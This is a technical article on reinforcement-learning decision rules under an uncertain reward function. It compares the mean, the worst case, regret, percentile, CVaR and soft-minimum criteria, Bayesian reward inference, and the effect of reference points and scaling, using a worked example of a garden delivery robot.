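# Choosing policies under an uncertain reward function: percentiles, conditional value at risk and the soft minimum

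## Uncertainty about the reward function and the rules between average and worst case

In reinforcement learning and planning, a reward function gives a numerical score to each action an agent can take in each state, and the agent tries to collect a high total. In many applications nobody knows the correct reward function, although textbook treatments give it to the agent at the start. A designer writes down an approximation, or the agent has to infer the scores from what people do and prefer, and in either case several reward functions may fit the evidence about equally well. The agent then has a probability distribution over reward functions and needs a rule for choosing how to behave. It can go by the average over the distribution or by the worst case. Other rules lie between these two, and some of the best known have a long history in finance.

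### Policies, returns and posteriors

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Given a reward function, every policy has a return, which is the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, usually with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step.

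Evidence about the reward function rarely singles out one candidate. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) gives an example with four states in which an expert's behaviour makes equally good sense whether the expert values the first, second or third of the states it keeps visiting. Regan and Boutilier (2012) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people asked about their preferences find it very hard to put exact numbers on their strength, and that rewards, unlike changes of state, can't be observed outside special settings. Even a reward function that a designer has written out in full can leave the question open. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer writes a robot's rewards with grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot then meets lava. Any score for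 lava would have produced the same behaviour on the terrain she was thinking of, so the numbers she chose give no information about the true reward for lava.

The posterior over reward functions gives the probability of each candidate after the agent has taken into account evidence such as demonstrations, stated preferences or a written reward. In practice it is nearly always a finite list of sampled candidates, each of which gives a policy one return. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) explain that a policy and a posterior together produce a distribution of returns, which a decision criterion reduces to a single number for ranking policies.

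A delivery robot that has to cross a garden illustrates how the criteria differ. It can take a shortcut straight over a planted strip, a verge that runs alongside the strip and clips its edge, or a detour that keeps to the paving. The robot has ten equally likely candidate reward functions, which differ in how much the owner minds about the plants. Under the first, trampling them is a disaster. Under the second it is a nuisance, and under the other eight it hardly matters compared with arriving early. We assume that the ten functions share a common scale, so returns under different functions can be compared.

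| Route | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Reward functions 3 to 10 | Mean return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −40 | 2 | 14 each | 7.4 | −40 |
| Verge | 1 | 4 | 8 each | 6.9 | 1 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 | 5 each | 5 | 5 |

### Not knowing the objective, and chance in the environment

The robot may skid on wet paving, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because it comes from chance in the environment itself. Uncertainty about whether the owner loved those plants is epistemic, since it comes from not knowing something that has an answer. Each return in the table is already an expectation over skids and other accidents, so the variation along a row is all epistemic.

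Over repeated crossings, a one-in-ten chance of skidding spoils about one crossing in ten, whereas a one-in-ten probability that reward function 1 is correct means that the shortcut returns −40 on every crossing or on none. Javed and colleagues point out that much of the literature on risk-averse reinforcement learning treats the reward function as known and deals with chance in the transitions. The same formulas work for an uncertain reward function, but with a different distribution as input, so a policy that is safe against skids may not protect the plants.

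Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual test, whether further information could reduce the uncertainty, and notes that a change of context can turn one kind into the other. If the owner cares about the plants only when guests are coming, a model with no variable for guests treats her displeasure as chance. Adding that variable makes her displeasure something the robot could find out.

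The test also needs a qualification that is important for reward functions. "Further information" usually means more data of the kind already at hand, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much of that data is collected, and can be reduced only by data from a different source. A thousand more demonstrations on paved paths would leave the robot as ignorant about the planted strip as before, while one demonstration near the strip might resolve the uncertainty. So an agent cannot always count on its posterior narrowing with time, and it may have to act while the spread is still wide.

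### Why the average leaves out the spread

The most familiar rule for acting under uncertainty is to maximize the expected value, which here means the average return over the posterior. An agent that follows this rule behaves exactly as if it were certain that the average reward function was the true one.

The reason is that returns are linear in rewards. Write u(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that an agent following a given policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return under a reward function r is then

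return(policy, r) = Σ u(s, a) · r(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. The visit counts u depend on the policy and the environment. They do not depend on r. Now let the posterior give probability pᵢ to candidate rᵢ, and average the return over the candidates:

Σᵢ pᵢ Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) = Σ u(s, a) · [Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ(s, a)].

The bracket on the right is the mean reward function, which gives each state and action its average score. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy is best for both.

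Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for processes with finitely many states and used it to simplify planning. An agent that wants the lowest expected loss can solve one ordinary planning problem with the mean reward function instead of a difficult direct minimization. Loss here is the gap between the return of the agent's policy and the best return attainable under the true reward function. The best attainable return varies between candidate reward functions, but the agent's choice of policy does not affect it, so maximizing the expected return also minimizes the expected gap. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on the same step for its measure of regret, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof beyond the finite case.

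In the garden, the shortcut's mean return is 0.1 × (−40) + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 14 = 7.4, the highest of the three, so the robot goes over the plants. None of the ten candidates gives the shortcut a return of 7.4, but a route that returned 7.4 under every candidate would rank equally, because the average ignores how much returns vary between candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who developed a method for inferring how uncertain a robot should be about its rewards, write that planning by the average "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

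The argument assumes that the posterior stays fixed while the policy runs. If the robot can ask the owner a question along the way and change course based on the answer, the spread of the posterior matters even to an agent that maximizes the average, because the value of the answer depends on that spread. The argument also shows only that an agent with no chance to learn more needs some other rule if it is to be cautious about its objective, not that using the mean is a mistake.

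### The worst case and its price

The oldest alternative is the worst-case rule, or maximin: for each policy find the lowest return over the candidate reward functions, then choose the policy for which this lowest return is highest. In symbols,

choose the policy that attains max over policies of min over r in C of return(policy, r),

where C is the set of candidates. In the garden the three minima are −40, 1 and 5, and the robot takes the detour.

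It gives up a lot by doing so, since the shortcut would have returned nearly three times as much under eight of the ten candidates. Regan and Boutilier call maximin policies conservative because they are chosen only for how they perform under the worst possible reward function. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describe a household robot that steers around an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could conceivably be lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a worst-case rule that kept their robot off actual lava in simulated terrain, but they concede that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

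The deeper problem is that the worst-case rule doesn't use the probabilities of the candidates in the set. We could add an eleventh reward function to the ten, with a probability of one in a million. Suppose the detour returns 0 under it, perhaps because the owner hates wheel marks on her paving, and the other two routes return what they did under reward function 1. Each mean return in the table changes by less than a ten-thousandth, but the detour's lowest return drops from 5 to 0. That is below the verge's lowest return of 1, so the worst-case rule now sends the robot along the verge.

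It is hard to exclude implausible reward functions from the set over which the worst case is taken. In the model of Ramachandran and Amir, better behaviour is exponentially more likely than worse but no behaviour is impossible, so every reward function with some probability before the demonstrations keeps some after them. The worst case over all reward functions with positive probability is therefore the same as it was under the prior, and the demonstrations have no effect on it. The usual remedy is to take the minimum over a finite sample from the posterior. This takes the demonstrations into account, since implausible reward functions seldom appear in a sample, but it makes the degree of caution depend on the number of samples, because adding samples can lower a policy's minimum but never raise it.

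The worst case can also be defined in more than one way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a minimum over whole trajectories, which scores the entire path with the one reward function that rates it lowest, with a minimum at each step, which can use a different reward function each time. The stepwise minimum is more pessimistic because it combines the worst scores of candidates that could not all be right. It was also more reliable in their tests. They suspected that sampling was the reason, since the stepwise minimum only needs a bad score for each type of terrain to appear somewhere in the sample, while the trajectory minimum needs a single candidate that scores all of them badly.

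Regan and Boutilier preferred to minimize the largest regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best policy under whichever reward function is true. The largest shortfalls are 45 for the shortcut, 6 for the verge and 9 for the detour, so this rule selects the verge. It is a less pessimistic way to use a set of candidate reward functions, but a far-fetched candidate can still change the result, because the rule depends on the size of the possible loss under each candidate and ignores how probable that candidate is.

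### The rules in between

The intermediate rules all give bad returns extra weight while still taking probabilities into account. Most of them need a number, the tail fraction q, that sets how far into the bad returns to look. It is the share of posterior probability, counted from the worst return upwards, on which a rule concentrates. With ten equally likely candidate reward functions, q = 0.1 covers a policy's worst return and q = 0.2 covers its two worst. The candidates that give the worst returns may differ from one policy to another.

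The percentile criterion, or value at risk (VaR), maximizes the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − q. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied it for both uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions, as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) maximizes the average return over the worst fraction q of the posterior, so unlike the percentile criterion, it accounts for how bad the returns in that fraction are. CVaR equals the mean at q = 1 and approaches the worst case as q approaches 0. The percentile criterion also approaches the worst case as q approaches 0, but it is roughly the median at q = 0.5 and never becomes the mean.

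Brown and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, with a weight lambda that ranges from 0 (CVaR alone) to 1 (the mean alone). The soft minimum, or entropic risk measure, averages over all candidate reward functions without a cut-off, giving low returns exponentially more influence. As its temperature tau increases, the result moves from the minimum toward the mean.

Distributionally robust optimization accounts for the possibility that the posterior itself may be wrong. It maximizes the expected return under the least favourable distribution in a set around the posterior. This is the same as maximizing the mean return if the set contains only the posterior, and the same as maximizing the worst-case return if it contains every distribution over the candidate reward functions.

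CVaR and the entropic risk measure have separate origins, but Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, classify both as convex risk measures. They also combine CVaR with a set of plausible distributions to get a rule with two parameters. Depending on their values, the rule gives the ordinary expected-value choice, CVaR under a single distribution, the best choice against the least favourable distribution in the set, or full minimax.

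Notation differs between papers, so their results are easy to misread when compared. Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues write alpha for 1 − q, so their alpha = 0.95 means q = 0.05. Both papers describe values of alpha from 0.9 to 1 as common, which corresponds to at most the worst tenth of the posterior. Löhr and colleagues work with losses, where higher is worse, and write tau for the tail fraction. Their tau is therefore q and is unrelated to the temperature of the soft minimum.

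The mean sends the robot over the plants and the worst case sends it round by the paving, while the rules in between can lead to any of the three routes. The percentile criterion at q = 0.2 favours the shortcut, which returns 14 with probability 0.8, because the −40 falls in the fifth of the posterior that the criterion leaves out. CVaR at the same q favours the detour, because the shortcut's two worst returns average −19 and the verge's average 2.5. With the tail widened to q = 0.5, CVaR favours the verge, at 5.8 against 5 for the detour and 0.8 for the shortcut.

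## Drawing candidate reward functions from the evidence

The garden example started with ten equally likely reward functions. In practice, an agent has to generate its candidates from evidence, and its method determines which bad outcomes can appear in the tail. Bayesian methods start from a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if a given reward function were the true one. A candidate's posterior probability is proportional to its likelihood times its prior probability. Ensemble methods skip this calculation and treat several trained neural networks as if they were posterior samples.

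### Demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what a demonstrator does, so it needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, from Ramachandran and Amir, is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the return, under reward function r, from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and b runs over the available actions. β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost never picks an inferior action. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of the action probabilities over all its state-action pairs.

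Suppose the robot sees the garden's owner cross once, by the detour. If we use each reward function's three returns as the Q-values, the ten candidates change as follows.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Functions 3 to 10 together | Route with the highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Shortcut |
| After it, with β = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 | Verge |
| After it, with β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.0006 | Detour |

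With β = 0.1, the owner may have made a poor choice, so the eight reward functions that favour the shortcut keep most of their probability, whereas with β = 1 a single crossing almost rules them out. Researchers usually fix β in advance, and this choice can also change how a cautious policy behaves. Brown, Niekum and Petrik set β to 10 in a small grid world, so reward functions under which the demonstrator had made a mistake remained plausible, and their CVaR policy differed from the demonstration in one state. With a much larger β, it matched every demonstrated action.

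There are too many possible reward functions to list, so the agent samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual loop. The agent starts from some reward function, proposes a slightly different one, solves the planning problem for the proposal to get its Q-values, and multiplies the proposal's likelihood by its prior. If this product is higher than the current function's, the agent moves to the proposal. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the two products, and counts the current function again if it stays. In the long run the chain visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The agent needs only the ratio of the products, so it never has to sum them over all reward functions.

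Planning takes the most computation, and the agent has to repeat it for every proposed reward function. One way to avoid this is to sample Q-values instead of rewards, because the agent can then calculate the rewards in a single step. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over possible next states. Bajgar, Gatsis and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a Markov chain sampler called ValueWalk in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but it still scales poorly to large problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced the chain with a neural network that outputs an approximate, bell-shaped distribution over Q-values, and trained it on Atari games from raw pixels.

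### Preferences

Comparisons between demonstrations remove the planning step altogether. If r(τ) is the sum of rewards along a trajectory τ, the usual model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory j to trajectory i as

P(j preferred to i | r) = exp(β r(τ_j)) / [exp(β r(τ_i)) + exp(β r(τ_j))].

To compute this likelihood, the agent only has to add up rewards along trajectories it already has. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses it in a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation. The method first trains a network to turn each game screen into 64 numerical features, then freezes the network and models the reward as a weighted sum of the features. The chain samples only the weights. Since the features never change, the agent can total them once for each demonstration,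 and checking a proposed set of weights then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons among 12 demonstrations, a laptop produced 100,000 proposals in about five minutes. For the same Atari games, standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce a single proposal.

The saving comes with a higher loss when the demonstrations are all good. In small grid worlds with 30 optimal demonstrations, the average loss was 0.006 for the standard method and 0.034 for reward extrapolation. Reward extrapolation had to create its own comparisons there, by ranking random behaviour below the demonstrations. Given 20 ranked demonstrations of mixed quality, it also reached 0.006, while the standard method had an average loss of about 3 because it treats every demonstration as an attempt at optimal behaviour.

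### A written reward

A reward function that a designer has written down can also serve as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she chose it because it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, and that it may mean little elsewhere. Their rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells on a path. Let w be a candidate for the true weights and v the weights she might write. Let φ(v) be the average feature totals of a robot that optimizes v in the design environment. The probability that she writes v is then proportional to exp(β w · φ(v)), where β now measures her skill as a designer. If she actually wrote v₀, the posterior is

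P(w | v₀) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ(v₀)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w · φ(v)) dv.

In the lava example, the lava entry of φ(v) is zero whatever reward she writes, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. Similarly, if two sensors always agree in the design environment, the written reward gives information only about the sum of their weights, so a robot that later finds them in conflict can't tell which one to trust.

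The normalizer Z(w) is the difficult part because it varies with w, so it doesn't cancel when a Markov chain compares two candidates, and because every term in it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of rewards that the designer might have written, and they found that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped. The other integrates over trajectories instead of written rewards and raises the result to the power β. This amounts to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from β imaginary demonstrations, each with the feature totals φ(v₀), so a better designer counts as more demonstrations. Planning with samples from either posterior also requires a zero point for the rewards.

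### Ensembles of neural networks

For large reward models, the common substitute for posterior sampling is to train several networks and treat each as one sample. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made several copies of a pretrained language model, gave each a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained each on its own random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes a design that needs less computation, with ten output layers on one frozen language model. The ten layers receive identical features and have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the same design and reports that the layers' rewards still differ by more than a constant offset.

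Random starting values and resampled data make the networks in such an ensemble differ, but no theorem guarantees that their spread matches a posterior. A reward function with posterior probability 0.1 may appear in more or fewer than a tenth of the networks.

### What the tail demands

An estimate of the mean return uses every sample, whereas CVaR at tail fraction q uses only the worst qN of N equally weighted samples. Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew 2,000 reward functions in each of two experiments, so each tail contained 100 samples at q = 0.05 and 20 at q = 0.01. They would have needed 200,000 draws per experiment to get 2,000 tail samples at q = 0.01.

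With ten samples, every q up to 0.1 gives the minimum. An agent that uses a ten-member ensemble at q = 0.05 is therefore following the worst-case rule. Even so, it may not be cautious, because there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten independent samples comes from the worst 5% of the posterior.

If the garden robot had to draw ten reward functions at random from the posterior, instead of having the full list, function 1 would be missing from 35% of such samples of ten. In 24% of samples, function 1 is missing and function 2 appears at most once, and CVaR at q = 0.2 then chooses the route over the plants instead of the detour it chose with the full list. The mean is also unreliable with ten samples, but it uses all of them, while CVaR discards most.

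Neighbouring steps of a Markov chain are nearly the same reward function, so they carry less information than the same number of independent samples. Brown, Coleman and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and thinned the rest by keeping every 20th, which left just under 10,000. Without thinning, a tail of 20 samples could all come from one brief visit to a bad region. It is sensible to run the chain again from a different starting point and score the chosen policy on the new samples. If the policy's tail average changes a lot, there were too few samples.

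Even with enough samples, an approximation can be good near the middle of the posterior and poor in the tail. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested their approximation on 100 random grid worlds, scaling returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. They used samples from ValueWalk as the reference posterior. Policies that maximized the mean scored 106 on average under the reference when planned with the approximation and 112 when planned with ValueWalk. For policies that maximized CVaR at q = 0.1, the tail averages were 50 and 62, about twice the gap. With the approximate posterior, switching from the mean to CVaR lowered the mean return by 17 points and raised the tail average by less than one point, well within measurement error.

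### How the samples mislead

If the sampled reward functions are all wrong in the same way, their spread is narrow, and every criterion in this family treats a narrow spread as a sign of safety. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and size, five from each of five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. The 25 were almost equally accurate on familiar data. When one model was used to select outputs that it scored highly, models from other pretrained networks rated those outputs much lower, but models from the same network also overrated them. There were also some errors that all 25 models shared.

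Proper posterior samples can share errors too. Brown, Coleman and colleagues tested their reward functions on a policy that does nothing, which in some Atari games survives for a very long time without scoring. In Beam Rider, this policy had the highest mean return under the posterior, but its fifth-percentile return was −1,557, far below that of any policy that played the game, so a tail criterion would have rejected it. In Seaquest, it had both the highest mean and the highest fifth percentile, 842 against about 25 for the best policy that played the game. A tail criterion would not have rejected it there, because nearly all the samples rewarded survival.

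The obvious check is against held-out preferences, which have to come from the kind of behaviour that the new policy will produce. An ordinary calibration curve isn't enough, because it only compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, and five identical networks could pass it with no spread. A more useful test for anyone who plans to use the spread is whether the ensemble's members disagree more where the ensemble is more wrong. Gleave and Irving ran this test on labels generated by a separate model, so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, even though their ensemble had predicted human choices with well-calibrated probabilities.

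**An overconfident likelihood.** The garden table showed how a high β can nearly eliminate a candidate after one observation. Multiplying the likelihoods has a similar effect if the demonstrator repeats a mistake, because each repetition counts as fresh evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their model of the designer has this weakness because it doesn't allow for systematic errors. Approximate inference can also add overconfidence. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) made inference much faster by fitting a single set of Q-values alongside a distribution over rewards, but this leaves out uncertainty about the best policy.

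One way to check the posterior is to simulate demonstrators with known rewards and count how often its 90% intervals contain the true values. In grid worlds, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues found that this happened 89% of the time for ValueWalk, 90% for their own method and 52% for Chan and van der Schaar's. Simulation tests the inference method but can't show that real people choose as the model assumes. To test that assumption, the agent can set aside some real demonstrations and measure how much probability its posterior gives to the actions in them. An overconfident posterior does badly on this test because it gives almost no probability to some of the actions people took.

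**A true reward outside the hypothesis class.** If no candidate resembles the true reward function, more evidence only concentrates the posterior on the least bad candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where probably no weighted sum of those values would represent the true reward well. Their robot also did worse when the designer wrote her reward in terms of a classifier's outputs, so that a weighted sum of the raw observations could not reproduce that reward exactly.

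A counterexample can help to distinguish missing features from a lack of evidence. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of doing nothing in Seaquest and sampled again, the do-nothing policy fell to last place on both the mean and the fifth percentile. The class had already contained suitable reward functions, but the original demonstrations had not singled them out. If the samples still misjudge a counterexample after the agent has learned from it, and the chain has run long enough, the features are probably at fault. This test only works for failures that someone has thought to demonstrate. Brown, Coleman and colleagues leave the automatic detection of missing features to future work, and say that their safety bounds hold only if the features are good, the chain mixes quickly and the preferences are accurate.

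## Choosing the zero point, the scale and the unit of comparison

The garden table lists a return of −40 under one reward function and a return of 14 under another, and the example assumes that both are in the same units. Reward functions inferred from evidence are not guaranteed to share units. Adding a constant to every return under one reward function, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the order of policies under that function. But a cautious criterion compares returns across reward functions, so its choice can depend on which of these equivalent versions the agent uses.

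### Shifts and changes of scale in the garden

Suppose the robot subtracts the shortcut's return from the return of every route, separately under each reward function. Under function 1, the returns of the shortcut, verge and detour change from −40, 1 and 5 to 0, 41 and 45. Under functions 3 to 10, they change from 14, 8 and 5 to 0, −6 and −9. The ranking of the routes under each function stays the same. But the lowest return is now 0 for the shortcut, −6 for the verge and −9 for the detour, so the worst-case rule selects the shortcut, which crosses the plants, instead of the detour along the paving.

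Changing the scale can also change which policy is chosen. With the original numbers, CVaR at q = 0.5 favoured the verge, at 5.8 against 0.8 for the shortcut. If the returns under function 1 are divided by ten, the shortcut's worst return is only −4. CVaR at the same q then favours the shortcut, at 8 against 5.6 for the verge and 4.1 for the detour.

Adding a constant c to a function with probability p doesn't change how the mean ranks the routes, because it adds p · c to the mean of every route. Rescaling a function can change the ranking: multiplying function 1 by 1.2 lowers the shortcut's mean from 7.4 to 6.6 and leaves the verge's at 6.9, so the verge now has the higher mean. An agent that maximizes the mean therefore needs a common scale too, but not a common zero point.

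Multiplying all ten functions by the same positive number doesn't change which policy the mean, the worst case, the percentile criterion or CVaR selects. It can change the selection under rules that penalize variance. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up to inverse reward design, compared several risk-averse planners and got the best results by subtracting the variance from the expected reward, with a coefficient of 1. Variance is in squared units, so a coefficient that works well on one scale may work badly on another. In the garden, subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 selects the detour. The same rule selects the verge if every return is divided by ten and the shortcut if every return is divided by a thousand, although the owner's preferences are the same in all three cases.

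### Where the arbitrary constants come from

Shifting a reward function's zero point doesn't change the usual likelihoods. In the Boltzmann model, adding c to all the Q-values of a reward function multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(βc), and the factor cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly prove that in inverse reward design, moving the zero point of the features, as when a designer switches from Celsius to kelvin, leaves the posterior over the weights unchanged. The returns do change, and by a different amount for each candidate. If the feature totals all move by φ₀, the return for a candidate with weights w changes by w · φ₀.

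Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The evidence did not constrain the constants, so they drifted at random as the Markov chain ran. When the planner looked for the worst reward function, the constants usually mattered more than the rewards.

The garden robot would have the same problem if function 3 had a constant of −100. Every route would then have its lowest return under function 3, at −86 for the shortcut, −92 for the verge and −95 for the detour. Function 3 is one of the eight under which the plants hardly matter, so the worst-case rule would choose the shortcut. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell at first suggested that stray constants would also spoil an average. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the constants add the same amount to every action, and Hadfield-Menell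 conceded that Filan might be right.

Adding a constant to a single reward function leaves its ranking of policies unchanged only if every policy's total reward rises by the same amount. Adding 1 to the reward at each step meets this condition when all policies run for the same number of steps, or all run for ever. If some policies end early, the addition favours those that run longer, which changes the preferences that the reward function represents.

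The likelihoods do depend on the scale of the rewards. They depend on the rewards and β only through their product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. When β is fixed, a reward function with large values describes a demonstrator who chooses very consistently, though she may not care much about the outcome. If she never makes a mistake, the likelihood keeps rising as the rewards are scaled up, and only the prior or an explicit limit keeps the inferred rewards from growing without bound.

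### Reference points

To remove the arbitrary constants, the agent can choose a reference and subtract the reference's return from its own under each candidate reward function. Any constant then appears in both returns and cancels. But the choice of reference can affect which action the agent picks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which the zero point is placed so that the second action's features are all zero. The second action's return is then zero under every candidate, so a worst-case planner chooses it unless the first action is better under every candidate. They then consider three possible references.

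One choice of zero point is the robot's initial state, which gets a value of zero under every candidate reward function. If the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is. This is reasonable for a machine that can safely stop, but much less so for a car on a motorway. The original garden numbers fit this convention if waiting at the gate is worth 0 to the owner under all ten functions. If the shortcut were the only route, the robot would then wait, because the shortcut's lowest return of −40 is worse than 0.

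Another possible reference is the training feature counts φ(v₀), the average feature totals that the robot would collect in the design environment by optimizing the written reward v₀. With this reference, a robot that is unsure of its rewards tries to behave as it would have in the design environment. The method assumes that this behaviour was good, which is also the assumption behind the posterior, and that the new environment still allows something similar.

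The remaining option is the logarithm of a normalizer,

c(w) = log ∫ exp(w · φ(τ)) dτ,

where the integral runs over all trajectories τ. Subtracting c(w) from the return w · φ(τ) gives the log probability of τ in a model where better trajectories under w are exponentially more likely. The planner therefore looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate. For the three garden routes, c comes to 5.02 under function 1, 5.35 under function 2 and 14.00 under the others. The best available returns are 5, 5 and 14, so in this case the log normalizer is nearly the same as comparing each route with the best one, and it leads to the same choice as minimizing the largest regret. With many trajectories of similar quality, c also grows with their number.

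The table below gives the lowest return of each route after the robot has subtracted the reference, and the resulting choices.

| Reference | Shortcut | Verge | Detour | Worst-case choice | CVaR choice, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the gate | −40 | 1 | 5 | Detour | Verge |
| Shortcut | 0 | −6 | −9 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Verge | −41 | 0 | −3 | Verge | Verge |
| Detour | −45 | −4 | 0 | Detour | Verge |
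| Log normalizer | −45.0 | −6.0 | −9.0 | Verge | Verge |

Each route has the best worst case when it is the reference, because every other route is worse than it under at least one of the ten functions. CVaR at q = 0.5 is less sensitive to the choice of reference, because gains under some functions can offset a loss under another in the same half of the posterior. Even so, it selects the shortcut when the shortcut is the reference. The shortcut has the highest mean in every row.

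In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell drew the general conclusion that if an agent is supposed to do something different when it doesn't know what to do, the designer has to specify what that is. The designer does this by choosing the reference point. The mathematics can't supply the fallback, because the agent needs it in exactly the cases where evidence about the rewards is lacking.

### Baseline regret

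A demonstrator's behaviour is a natural reference for an agent that learns from demonstrations. Brown and colleagues define the baseline regret of a policy as

baseline regret(policy, r) = return(policy, r) − return(baseline policy, r),

where the baseline is usually the demonstrator's policy. Despite the name, higher is better, and a positive value means that the policy beats the baseline under r. The agent can put this quantity in place of the return in any of the criteria, so that CVaR, for example, becomes the average margin over the baseline in the worst fraction q of the posterior.

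Using baseline regret instead of plain returns changes which reward functions end up in the tail. With plain returns, the tail contains candidates under which the policy scores low, including those under which every policy scores low and the agent's choice makes little difference. With baseline regret, it contains the candidates under which the policy does worst compared with the demonstrator. In a small grid world that Brown and colleagues built around an ambiguous demonstration, the two versions lead to different routes.

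The agent seldom has the demonstrator's complete policy, but it can estimate the baseline's return from a handful of demonstrations if the reward is a weighted sum of features. It adds up the discounted features along each of the m demonstrations and averages the totals:

μ = (1/m) Σ over demonstrations Σ over steps t of γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ),

where γ is the discount factor. The baseline's return under weights w is then w · μ, with no further planning. The training feature counts of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work the same way, except that the behaviour comes from the written reward instead of a demonstrator. It also comes from a different environment, so the robot may have no way of matching it.

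If a demonstration stops early, subtracting its return may not fully remove the arbitrary constants. With a discount factor of 0.95, a constant of 1 per step adds 20 to the return of a policy that runs forever, but only about 8 to a demonstration that a researcher cut off after ten steps. The subtraction then leaves about 12, and candidates with different constants are left with different amounts. The constants cancel exactly only if the policy and the baseline cover the same discounted number of steps.

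Baseline regret also relies on the baseline being acceptable. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in reinforcement learning which found regret more appropriate than absolute performance when a good baseline policy is available. With a bad baseline, caution guards against doing worse than a bad policy. If the garden robot's only demonstration came from a careless visitor who took the shortcut, the worst-case rule applied to baseline regret would make the robot take the shortcut too, as in the second row of the table. The shortcut would look safe because it is the only choice that can never do worse than the visitor's demonstration.

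### Fixing the scale

Subtracting a reference does not change the scale of each reward function. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the agent can rescale each candidate's weights so that their squares add up to 1 (unit norm). No candidate can then dominate the tail merely because its weights are large. This method assumes that the person cares equally strongly overall under every candidate, and its result depends on the units the designer uses to measure the features.

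Two candidate reward functions, A and B, each give 1 point for every minute saved. A deducts 54 points for a trampled plant, and B deducts 1. After rescaling to unit norm, the penalties are 1.00 and 0.71, so a trampled plant is 1.4 times as bad under A as under B. If the designer had measured time in hours, both would have given 60 points per hour, and the rescaled penalties would be 0.67 and 0.017, a ratio of 40. The choice of unit doesn't change the owner's preferences. Dividing each feature by its typical spread first would remove the dependence on units but make the result depend on the data used to measure the spread.

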